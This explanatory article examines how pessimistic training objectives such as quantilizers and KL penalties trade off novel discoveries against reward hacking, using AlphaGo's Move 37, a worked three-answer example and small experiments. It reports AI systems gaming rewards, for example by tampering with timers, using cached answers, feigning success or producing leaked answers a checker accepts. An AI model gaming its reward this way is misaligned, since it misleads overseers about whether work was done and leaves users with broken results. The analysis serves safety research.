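# Telling novel good behavior from novel bad behavior under pessimistic objectives

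## Why unfamiliar behavior is a problem for cautious training

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when it earns a high score, called the reward. The reward is usually an imperfect measure of what the developers want. A system that searches hard for high rewards may find behavior nobody has seen before, which may be a real improvement or a way to score well without doing the job. Pessimistic training objectives guard against such cheating by penalizing all unfamiliar behavior, including real improvements. AI safety researchers disagree about how avoidable this is and how much it matters.

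### Move 37

The standard example of a good surprise is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls that Go players learn from an early age to make this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some of those watching thought the operator had made a mistake. His recollection is reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the professional commentators also thought the move was a mistake at first. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo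 needed it to win. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), an analysis by the later Go program KataGo, KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

Shortly after the match, DeepMind wrote on Google's blog that, according to its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commented on the games in English, told the American Go E-Journal that a programmer had found a similar figure in AlphaGo's files. Redmond, who added that he did not really understand the mechanics, said the move was at the edge of AlphaGo's search until the analysis of possible continuations made it the first choice. This fits the design described on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, in which one neural network, first trained on thousands of expert games, selects moves and another predicts the winner. A move can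 therefore look very odd by the standard of human play but very likely to win.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes training systems on an overseer's approval of each step instead of on later outcomes, explains that the odd behavior turned out well because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. The rules leave no way to seem to win without winning. Where the reward may be wrong, a strategy that baffles people may be a good one that humans never discovered, or a bad one that scores well only because it leads into unfamiliar conditions where the reward no longer tracks what its designers wanted. Farquhar and colleagues add that people may not notice they are in this position, and that those who do may be unable to decide which explanation is right.

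Even in Go, it can be hard to tell a good unfamiliar move from a mistake. In the fourth game, AlphaGo answered a brilliant move by Lee with a plain mistake, move 79, and lost. In the fifth, an early AlphaGo move also looked like a mistake, but the match notes in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) left open whether it was "a creative and effective new move". Later in that game, AlphaGo let a group of its stones die. In his commentary *Challenge Match*, Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, checked the program's data to see whether this was another blunder. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had barely changed, so Fan concluded that the program was not confused in the way it had been in game four. By move 68 the estimate had passed 70%, and AlphaGo won, though Fan still thought the sacrifice was a foolish choice for anyone looking for the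 best move.

Fan's check was sensible because AlphaGo had learned its estimate from games with a correct final result. The estimate could be wrong for a while, as in game four, but the end of the game exposed the error. If the reward itself is faulty, an exploit raises the system's estimate of success just as a discovery does, and the estimate stays high to the end because the faulty reward confirms it. An observer therefore can't tell an exploit from a discovery by looking at the system's confidence.

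### Policies, rewards and exploits

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do or say, usually by giving each possible action or answer a probability in each situation. A reference policy is a known policy that designers compare a new policy with or keep it close to. For AlphaGo, a natural reference policy would be expert human play, under which move 37 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. For a language model, it is commonly the model before reinforcement learning, sometimes called the base policy. Behavior counts as novel when it is rare or absent under the reference policy or in the data used to fit the reward.

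The true reward of a behavior is how well it fulfills the designers' intentions. This cannot be observed directly during training, so training optimizes a proxy reward, such as a model that predicts human ratings or a suite of tests for computer code. In Go the two rewards are the same, at least at the end of the game, but elsewhere they can easily differ. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose designers want a clean house with everything in its place. If its reward depends on how much clutter is visible, the robot could score well by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

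Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward through behavior whose true reward is low. Such a behavior is called an exploit. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, a game-playing system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success. In the same collection, algorithms proposed quantum optics experiments that people dismissed as impossible and later validated. Dharna and colleagues attribute breakthroughs and exploits to the same optimization process, which seems right because the process responds to the score, and the score is high in both cases.

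Language models provide more practical examples. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating these models, lists four mechanisms of reward hacking: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting a test suite or other visible cases, manipulating the environment in which the task runs, and neglecting aspects of quality that nobody measures. It cites reports by METR, which evaluates advanced models, of systems that used visible tests or cached answers or tampered with the timer meant to measure them. On one reward-hacking benchmark it discusses, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model trained with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. One pair of models cannot establish a general rule, but the result is consistent with stronger optimization finding more exploits.

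### An example with three answers

Suppose someone asks a language model to make a program run faster, and the model has three possible answers. The routine answer is a modest, familiar improvement. The novel good answer is a new algorithm that is correct and much faster. The novel exploit tampers with the timer, so the program appears much faster but the user gets something broken.

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
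|---|---|---|---|
| Routine answer | 0.9998 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Novel good answer | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Novel exploit | 0.0001 | 1 | −1 |

The designers see the first two columns of numbers. The last column is what they care about and do not see.

The proxy equals the true reward for the routine answer and the novel good answer, which together make up 99.99% of the reference policy's outputs. An audit of a few thousand typical outputs would therefore probably find no errors. The average true reward under the reference policy is 0.9998 × 0.5 + 0.0001 × 1 − 0.0001 × 1 = 0.4999, and the average proxy reward is 0.5001.

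Suppose training maximizes only the proxy. The trained policy never gives the routine answer, because that answer scores 0.5 and the other two score 1. Always giving the novel good answer, always giving the exploit, and any mixture of the two all score 1. If *p* is the share of novel good answers in the mixture, the average true reward is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Accidents of training, such as which answer the system happened to try first, determine the mixture. An even split gives an average of 0, which is worse than leaving the model alone. Maximization beats the routine answer only when 2*p* − 1 is greater than 0.5, that is, when more than three quarters of the novel answers are good.

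An error that used to occur once in ten thousand answers can thus come to occur in every answer. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that if the reward differs even rarely from what the designers value, the trained policy can lead to very bad situations. An error's rarity under the old policy offers little protection, because optimization favors high-scoring behavior however rare it was.

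The reference probability also does not help to choose between the two novel answers, because it is 0.0001 for both. If their true rewards were swapped, the visible columns would stay the same, so any rule that uses only those columns must treat the two answers the same, unless it breaks the tie arbitrarily. Real systems have more data than these two numbers, and whether the extra data can separate the two cases is a harder question with its own proofs and experiments.

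### What caution does to the example

Pessimism means valuing an option by a low but plausible estimate of its reward, so options with little evidence score worse. Suppose the designers are sure that the routine answer is worth 0.5, but know only that the true reward of each of the two unfamiliar answers lies between −1 and 1. A fully pessimistic rule values both unfamiliar answers at −1 and picks the routine one. This avoids the exploit, which would have been 1.5 worse than the routine answer, but also gives up the novel good answer, which would have been 0.5 better.

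With these numbers and no further information, that is a fair trade-off, but it would be a poor one if the new algorithm were worth 100. Farquhar and colleagues say the trade-off depends on the stakes on each side and on how likely training is to find each kind of strategy. They also say their own cautious method would have made Move 37 difficult, if not impossible, to achieve. Silver recalls that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned purely by playing itself. Over 40 days it rediscovered the opening patterns that human players had refined over thousands of years, then discarded some of them for its own variations, which top players now study. A penalty on departing from human play would have discouraged those variations, and they might never have been found.

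Designers also need to measure how far a new policy has moved from the reference policy. They commonly use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is the average, weighted by the new policy's probabilities, of the natural logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its reference probability, and its unit is the nat. A policy that always gives the routine answer has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.9998), or about 0.0002 nats. A policy that always gives the novel good answer and one that always gives the exploit both have a KL divergence of ln(1/0.0001), or about 9.21 nats. Cohen and colleagues describe the KL divergence as how much evidence, on average, the new policy's behavior gives an observer that it is not the reference policy. They regard staying close to a familiar policy as a reasonable defense against catastrophe, but one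 that "limits the upside of RL" because it gives up the best policies.

Coverage is how much probability the reference policy or a dataset gives to the desired behavior. In the example, the coverage of the novel good answer is 0.0001. A sample of 10,000 answers from the reference policy would contain one novel good answer on average, with a chance of about 37% (0.9999 raised to the power 10,000) of containing none. When coverage is this low, a method that learns only from the sample may have no example of the answer it should prefer. Drawing more samples solves that problem, but the exploit appears as often as the novel good answer and has the same proxy reward.

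Every method below has to deal with these same three answers. Quantilizers and KL penalties are both meant to keep behavior close to the reference policy. Quantilizers choose at random among the better-scoring part of known behavior, and KL penalties lower a policy's score for departing from it. Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed dataset and assumes the worst about actions with little data. Methods that bound the reward from below let a policy move far from familiar behavior as long as the lower bound there is still good. Deference leaves decisions about unfamiliar actions to a judge the designers trust, usually a person. The last approach is to repair the reward so that the exploit no longer scores 1 and the system can search freely.

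## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better known options

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. If the agent maximizes expected profit, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash. The designers could penalize crashes, but they would also have to anticipate every other kind of damage, and a more capable agent will find more kinds.

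Taylor's alternative does not need a complete list of dangers. The agent samples its actions from a distribution of ordinary behavior, for example the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. A maximizer with the goal of lowering the rate of cancer might raise the rate of some other fatal disease, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. People hardly ever choose such a plan, so an agent that samples from human behavior is unlikely to choose it either, however well it scores. Its goal still makes the agent favor useful actions that people seldom take. MIRI calls this a compromise between a human and a maximizer, and accepts that such agents reduce "both the benefits and the risks" of very capable AI.

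### The rule and its guarantee

A quantilizer needs a reference policy, a proxy reward and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. It ranks the possible actions from highest to lowest proxy reward, then adds up their reference probabilities in that order until the total reaches *q*. If the last action's probability would push the total past *q*, only the part needed to reach *q* counts. The quantilizer then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities it counted. With *q* = 0.1, it takes a random action from the top 10% of the reference policy's behavior. With *q* = 1, it imitates the reference policy, and as *q* approaches 0, it approaches a maximizer that can use only actions the reference policy sometimes takes.

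The counted probabilities add up to *q*, and the agent's own probabilities must add up to 1, so the agent divides each counted probability by *q*. Write *D*(*a*) for the reference probability of an action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) for the quantilizer's. Then *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q* for an action that counts in full, *Q*(*a*) is smaller for one that counts in part, and *Q*(*a*) = 0 for the rest. In every case

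*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*,

so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was.

Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of an action, the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds its true reward, and suppose this is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is the sum of *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) over all actions. Each term is at most 1/*q* times the matching term *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*), so the whole sum is at most 1/*q* times the reference policy's expected hidden cost. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions have high hidden costs. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 10 times the reference policy's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

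Taylor also proved that no other method gets more proxy reward with the same guarantee on hidden cost. Suppose designers know only that the reference policy's expected hidden cost is small, and want a policy whose expected cost is at most 1/*q* times as large wherever the cost lies. All of the cost might lie on a single action, so the new policy can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the reference policy does. This caps the probability of each action *a* at *D*(*a*)/*q*. The quantilizer gets the most proxy reward under these caps by giving the best-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1. The proof also shows that a policy has no guarantee if it uses any action that the reference policy never takes, because that action's cost could be anything.

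The theorem assumes that hidden costs are never negative, meaning that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that if the true reward can exceed the proxy by up to *c*, the guarantee weakens by a further (1 − *q*)*c*/*q*, or 99*c* at *q* = 0.01. This is because hidden benefits in the reference policy can mask hidden harms of the same size. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have a limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If only the harms have a limit, either imitation or full maximization has the best guarantee, and quantilizers in between have weaker ones. This matters for discoveries because a proxy built from familiar examples may well underrate a new idea.

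### The three answers again

In the example of the program that should run faster, the two novel answers tie at the top of the ranking, above the routine answer. Each novel answer has a reference probability of 0.0001. Dividing by *q* gives the following results.

| *q* | Routine answer | Novel good answer | Novel exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5001 | 0.4999 |
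| 0.01 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.0002 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

As *q* decreases, the good answer and the exploit become more likely together, and the mean true reward keeps falling. The exploit has a hidden cost of 2, so the reference policy's expected hidden cost is 0.0002. At *q* = 0.01, the guarantee limits the expected hidden cost to 0.02, and the quantilizer reaches exactly that limit. The guarantee holds, but quantilizing has made the results slightly worse, and the best choice in this example is *q* = 1, which means no optimization.

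Quantilizers do better when a good answer is uncommon but not novel. Suppose the reference policy also gives a well-known but laborious optimization 1% of the time, with proxy and true rewards of 0.9. At *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer gives this answer 98% of the time and each novel answer 1% of the time, for a mean true reward of 0.882. The reference policy would average about 0.504, while a maximizer would still choose only between the two novel answers. Taylor's case for limited optimization is strongest here because most of the available improvement comes from behavior that is much more common than the exploits, and the agent can get it without searching as far as the exploits' end of the distribution. The quantilizer is still no more likely to choose the new algorithm than the broken timer.

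### Tests in games and gridworlds

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which he knew the true reward and gave the agents a flawed proxy.

- In Mountain Car, the agent should drive a car out of a valley to a finish line as fast as possible. The proxy rewards being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward without falling. The proxy rewards leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the ordinary game score, but the designer objects to one trick, which is to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely.

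Human players supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded attempts respectively. For each quantilizer, Carey trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction *q* of the recordings, ranked by proxy reward. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three games. One parked on the right-hand hill, one leaned forward and fell over, and one trapped the ball. The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the maximizers every time. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, which learned from only about 38 recordings, also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with larger *q* did not. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines. The evidence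 for the gain in Hopper is thin, since he made five training runs per setting and his methods description covers only values of *q* from 0.125 to 0.5.

In theory, Video Pinball should have suited quantilizers best, because it's the only one of the three games in which the hidden part of the reward can't be positive. Carey points out that a trained network only approximates the ideal quantilizer and learns from a sample of the reference behavior instead of the full distribution. The proven bound therefore doesn't strictly cover any of the agents he tested.

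In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) used the same idea without a human reference. They study agents that see a corrupt reward in some states, like a household robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. They first prove that if any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can do well in the worst case. The robot can't tell whether the reward for showering is false and the reward for baking cakes real, or the other way round, because its observations fit both.

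They then assume that corrupt states are few and high rewards are common. Their quantilizing agent explores until it has seen every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt. With the threshold at about 0.97, the assumptions ensure that at least 32 or so states qualify, so the agent has at most about a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt one. Its average true reward is then within about 0.06 of the best possible. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can miss almost all of the possible true reward, because it goes to whichever state has the highest observed reward.

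Everitt and colleagues illustrated this in a small world of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good tiles were worth 0.9. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, settled on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01 with four good tiles. A quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.2 averaged 0.38, 0.59 and 0.74 with one, two and four good tiles. This is close to the 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 expected from picking at random among the high-scoring tiles. The results varied widely between runs because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed on it. With one good tile and a threshold of 0.8, the quantilizing agent averaged only 0.05.

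This version does not penalize solutions for being unfamiliar. The outcome depends on how many good solutions there are for each corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues apply this to a well-known boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to circle in a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent willing to give up 20% of the score would have many winning strategies to choose from and would probably pick one. A discovery that only one strategy can achieve would not have this advantage.

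### Finding a reference policy to trust

Taylor's guarantees are all relative to the reference policy. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), compare a quantilizer to someone picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if the person cannot vouch for any particular apple. But they ask where a trusted heap would come from, and how anyone would estimate its average error. They also worry that lowering *q* seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

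The three-answer example shows how hard the estimate is. If designers audit 3,000 typical outputs and find no exploit, they can be 95% confident only that exploits make up less than about 0.1% of outputs, which is ten times the real rate. If each exploit has a hidden cost of 2, they must allow for an expected cost of 0.002 under the reference policy and 0.2 at *q* = 0.01. That may be acceptable for a slow program. If one output in a million could be a catastrophe, no audit of practical size would give a useful bound. MIRI also notes a problem with ordinary actions that tend to have very good or very bad consequences. If large hidden harms and benefits cancel out in normal human behavior, the quantilizer can multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

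One practical option is to use a language model as the reference policy. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests training a model on human text and prompting it to describe how a good and capable person would do the task. The designers can then take many samples, score them, and pick at random from the top fraction. But the model may imitate someone who wrongly believes he is good, and a commenter on the post argued that such flaws in the training data matter more than the statistical risk added by selecting high-scoring samples.

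### Ordinary steps, extraordinary plans

The 1/*q* limit applies to each single choice the agent makes. If the agent quantilizes many decisions separately and their harms add up, the total expected harm stays within 1/*q* times the reference policy's. If the harm comes from a combination of decisions, the factors multiply. At *q* = 0.125, quantilizing makes any one action at most 8 times as likely, but it can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely.

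The problem is much worse for longer plans. Suppose that tampering with the timer takes 13 small edits, and that the reference policy makes each of them half the time, independently of the others. The probability that it makes all 13 is about 0.00012, close to that of the exploit in the example. An agent that quantilizes edit by edit with *q* = 0.5, and ranks each edit by the final score it leads to, can make all 13 every time. The reference policy often makes each edit, but the whole plan has become about 8,000 times as likely. A new algorithm that takes 13 ordinary edits would become more likely in the same way.

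The standard reply is to quantilize over complete plans, as Carey's theory does by treating a whole policy as one action. With *q* = 0.5, the probability of the 13-edit exploit would then at most double, but so would that of the new algorithm, and the agent would improve very little on any single step. Everitt and colleagues also found that many different policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state, in which case choosing at random among high-scoring policies gives no protection. They propose sampling policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states, but say this takes too much computation to be practical.

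An agent that can build other agents raises a similar problem. An older proposal, satisficing, tells an agent to accept any option above some threshold, and building a powerful maximizer is one way to reach that threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if the reference policy rarely does so. But *Embedded Agency* cautions that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or designs a successor.

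### Discovery and disaster are both rare

Jermyn's main objection is that the reference policy makes both great harm and great discovery improbable. A model that imitates a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world, and also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Lowering *q* makes both more likely. The samples may then include the work of an unusually gifted biologist at her best, or of a deceptive AI posing as one. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

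He adds that the method takes a lot of compute. The number of samples grows in proportion to 1/*q*, while the selection they provide, measured in bits, grows only with the logarithm of 1/*q*. Picking one answer from 10,000 samples provides about 13 bits. Bigger models and longer training may well be a more efficient way to get better answers.

Commenters on Jermyn's post offered two ways around this. One was to train a second model on the selected outputs, which would avoid drawing the samples each time. The other was to feed good outputs back into the reference model, so that its typical output gradually improves. That could reach answers the original model would almost never produce, but the guarantee weakens with each round. After three rounds at *q* = 0.1, an action can be 1,000 times as likely as it was under the policy the designers trusted. The commenter who suggested the second model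 also defended quantilizers as a tool for cases where the reference policy is safe and the task needs only mild selection. The theorem supports that use, but most discoveries fall outside it.

### Is the cost worth paying?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe, traces quantilizers to the intuition that reward hacking takes more optimization to find than the desired behavior does. In the example, this holds if the desired behavior is the laborious optimization, but not if it is the new algorithm. The paper says quantilizers and satisficers would carry "a significant performance cost" because they restrict an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where the reward is sound. It therefore does not expect their benefits to justify the lost performance, and puts more weight on better oversight. This is a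 forecast, because the paper also says that most methods for limiting optimization have not been tested in frontier systems, with the exception of the step-by-step approval that Farquhar and colleagues proposed.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), by contrast, argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. It claims that training never produces a system that satisfies its objective exactly, and that the objective never fully matches what the designers want. If capable agents also tend to seek power and resources, it argues, strong optimization under these mismatches leads to a loss of human control. Both positions could be correct, because some limit may be necessary even if a uniform one like *q* sacrifices too much performance.

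Work on language models has so far tended to use milder versions of the idea. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies Best-of-N, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, along with softer variants that sometimes return a lower-scoring answer. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the selection strength at which the true reward stops improving. In the experiments, this hedging reduced reward hacking and improved the trade-off between reward and departure from the original model, with little extra computation. Like *q*, the setting controls only how much to trust the proxy overall.

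## KL penalties: paying for each departure from a reference policy

A quantilizer puts a hard limit on how much more likely an action can become than under the reference policy, while a KL penalty lowers a policy's score more the further it departs from that reference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, call such penalties ubiquitous. Developers use them to prevent destructive updates and to keep a language model from forgetting its earlier training.

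The penalty has another purpose in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers fit a reward model to people's judgments of sample answers, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is most reliable on answers like those samples. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the main reason for the penalty is to keep the policy's answers similar to them, which limits the damage from the reward model's errors.

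### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, let *r*(*y*) be the proxy reward of an answer *y*, π_ref(*y*) its probability under the reference policy, and π(*y*) its probability under the new policy. Training maximizes

*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*)*r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln[π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)].

The first sum is the average proxy reward and the second is the KL divergence. The positive number β is the price per nat.

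The best policy has an exact formula. Multiply each reference probability by exp(*r*(*y*)/β), add up the results and call the total *Z*. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1 again:

π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z*.

To see that this policy is the best one, solve the formula for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β ln[π*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)] + β ln *Z*. Put this into the objective, and the reference probabilities cancel:

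*J*(π) = β ln *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so *J* is highest when π equals π*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes π* as the base policy exponentially tilted by the reward.

If π_ref(*y*) is 0, then π*(*y*) is 0 whatever the reward. This rules out both exploits and discoveries that the reference policy never produces. Neural networks rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice how rare the answer is under the reference policy matters more.

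The other consequence concerns the odds between two answers *a* and *b*. Since *Z* cancels,

π*(*a*)/π*(*b*) = [π_ref(*a*)/π_ref(*b*)]·exp([*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)]/β).

If the two answers have the same proxy reward, the exponential is 1 and their odds are the same as under the reference policy for every β. The penalty therefore can't favor a discovery over an exploit with the same score. It only changes their combined probability. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simplified model of training, where a penalty on the split between good and bad answers changes the total probability of bad answers but leaves the ratios among them constant.

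### The three answers at different prices

For the program that should run faster, the formula gives these results.

| β | Routine answer | Novel good answer | Novel exploit | KL divergence (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.004 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 97.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.12 | 0.514 | 0.486 |
| 0.05 | 18.5% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 6.5 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
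| 0.02 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |

The change between β = 0.1 and β = 0.05 is abrupt. At 0.1, a novel answer's advantage of 0.5 in proxy reward multiplies its odds relative to the routine answer by e⁵, or about 148. Halving β squares that factor, to about 22,000, which is more than enough to overcome a starting probability of 1 in 10,000. A developer who sees only the proxy reward might well take its jump from 0.514 to 0.908 for success, but the true reward falls from 0.486 to about 0.09. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that, in training generally, the pressure to collapse onto a few outcomes comes from maximizing expected reward, and a KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning.

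The penalty, like a quantilizer, does better with the laborious optimization, which the reference policy gives 1% of the time. At β = 0.055, close to the best setting, the penalized policy gives this answer 84% of the time and each novel answer about 5% of the time, for a mean true reward of about 0.78. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 reached 0.882. It did better because it multiplies the probabilities of the laborious optimization and the exploit by nearly the same factor, while the penalized policy multiplies the exploit's probability by an extra factor of 6 because the exploit scores slightly higher. With other numbers, the penalty could do better than the quantilizer.

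### The case for the penalty

A KL penalty also works without a list of possible exploits. If the reference policy almost never does something, a policy that does it often incurs a large penalty, whatever its proxy reward. For example, suppose the reference policy gives a particular answer once in 10,000 times. If the total KL divergence is limited to 0.1 nats, no policy can give that answer more than about 2.3% of the time, and with 1 nat the limit is about 16%. Cohen and colleagues prefer the KL divergence to other measures of distance for this reason. π* also has the highest average proxy reward of all policies with the same KL divergence from the reference.

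The KL penalty also suppresses large discoveries less than a quantilizer does, because it grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. At β = 0.1, a 1-in-10,000 answer overtakes a common one when its proxy reward is about 0.92 higher. A 1-in-a-million answer needs an advantage of about 1.4, and a 1-in-a-billion answer about 2.1. If the new algorithm had a value of 100 and the proxy reflected this, it would easily overtake common answers. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could raise the probability of a 1-in-a-million answer to at most 1 in 10,000, however valuable the answer was. This argument for the KL penalty is weakened by the fact that an answer with a false proxy reward of 100 would overtake common answers just as easily.

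An ideal penalty also preserves variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, the penalized optimum is unique and also gives every action some probability, so good answers may become rarer but never disappear. Kwa and colleagues also point to language model experiments by Gao and others, in which true performance began to fall when the KL divergence grew too large. Staying close to the reference policy can therefore help even when nobody knows what the exploits are.

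### Multiplication with a faulty checker

The equal-odds result predicts that training neither creates nor removes reward hacking among the answers a checker accepts. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this for verifiable rewards, which a checking program computes, on a task small enough to calculate every probability exactly. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether training on imperfect checkers amplifies a model's existing hacks or only passes them on.

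The task has 64 prompts, each asking for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers are the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The checker accepts the right answer and one designated wrong string, the leak. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts share the same leak, from one (each prompt has its own) to all 64, while keeping the checker's rate of false acceptances constant.

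The model is a two-layer transformer with only 101,706 parameters. Li and colleagues first trained it on a mixture of correct answers, random strings and a small share of leaks. After this training, it answered correctly 44.1% of the time. Averaged over prompts, 12.8% of its accepted answers were leaks, a figure they call the hack fraction.

Accepted answers all have a reward of 1 and rejected ones a reward of 0, so at the KL optimum the probability of every accepted answer rises by the same factor. The hack fraction therefore stays at its starting value for every β, which Li and colleagues confirmed numerically. But actual training changes a network's weights in small steps, and often uses little or no KL penalty. When the researchers trained the transformer this way without a penalty and gave each prompt its own leak, the hack fraction fell to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97.4%. With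 one leak shared by all prompts, the hack fraction averaged 16.0% and accuracy 84.0%.

With the shared leak, the ten runs ended with hack fractions between 2% and 56%, and the median, 11%, was slightly below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, the hack fraction for the shared leak rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average, while it still fell with separate leaks. Under plain gradient descent, the hack fraction for the shared leak reached 100% and accuracy fell to zero. In nearly every setting, leaks shared by more prompts did better, but whether a given leak ended above or below its starting level depended on the learning rate.

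This happens because all prompts use the same weights. When a wrong string is accepted on one prompt, the update makes it more likely on other prompts too. When it is rejected on a prompt, the update makes it less likely, and the effect is stronger the more often the model gives the string there. A string therefore tends to become less likely if it is accepted on few prompts and more likely if it is accepted on most. To test this explanation, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, so that no prompt could affect another. The hack fraction then no longer depended on how many prompts shared the leak, and with the universal leak the copies kept an accuracy of 95.9%.

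Li and colleagues also derived a formula for this mechanism. Averaged over each experimental condition and training step, it predicted the direction of the exact effect between prompts 93% of the time. For individual prompts it was right only 70% of the time, and other effects were about as large. The mechanism depends on what the checker accepts rather than what is correct, so a broadly useful new method should also benefit from it if the network represents that method the same way across tasks. The correct answers in this task differ between prompts, and the experiments did not test such a method.

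Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty in the condition where each prompt has its own leak. As β rose to 0.3, the hack fraction rose from about 10 points below its starting value back to that value, as the filter result predicts, while accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. Much of this loss follows from the equal-odds result. If about 13% of accepted answers are wrong and their odds can't change, accuracy can't exceed about 87%, even when the model gives only accepted answers. The penalty prevented a real improvement in this condition, because the model trained without it had learned to avoid the leaks. They conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the reference policy's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach. With a shared leak and a high learning rate, the reference policy's mix could be much better.

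The same setup shows that it matters which errors developers fix. Li and colleagues gave each prompt both a shared leak and one of its own, then removed either the shared leak or all the separate ones. Both repairs removed the same number of false acceptances, but accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared leak and 90.9% after removing the separate ones. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

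These results come from a very small model whose designers planted the leaks in its earlier training. They show how further training affects errors the model already makes. The effect may be different for an exploit that the model discovers during that further training.

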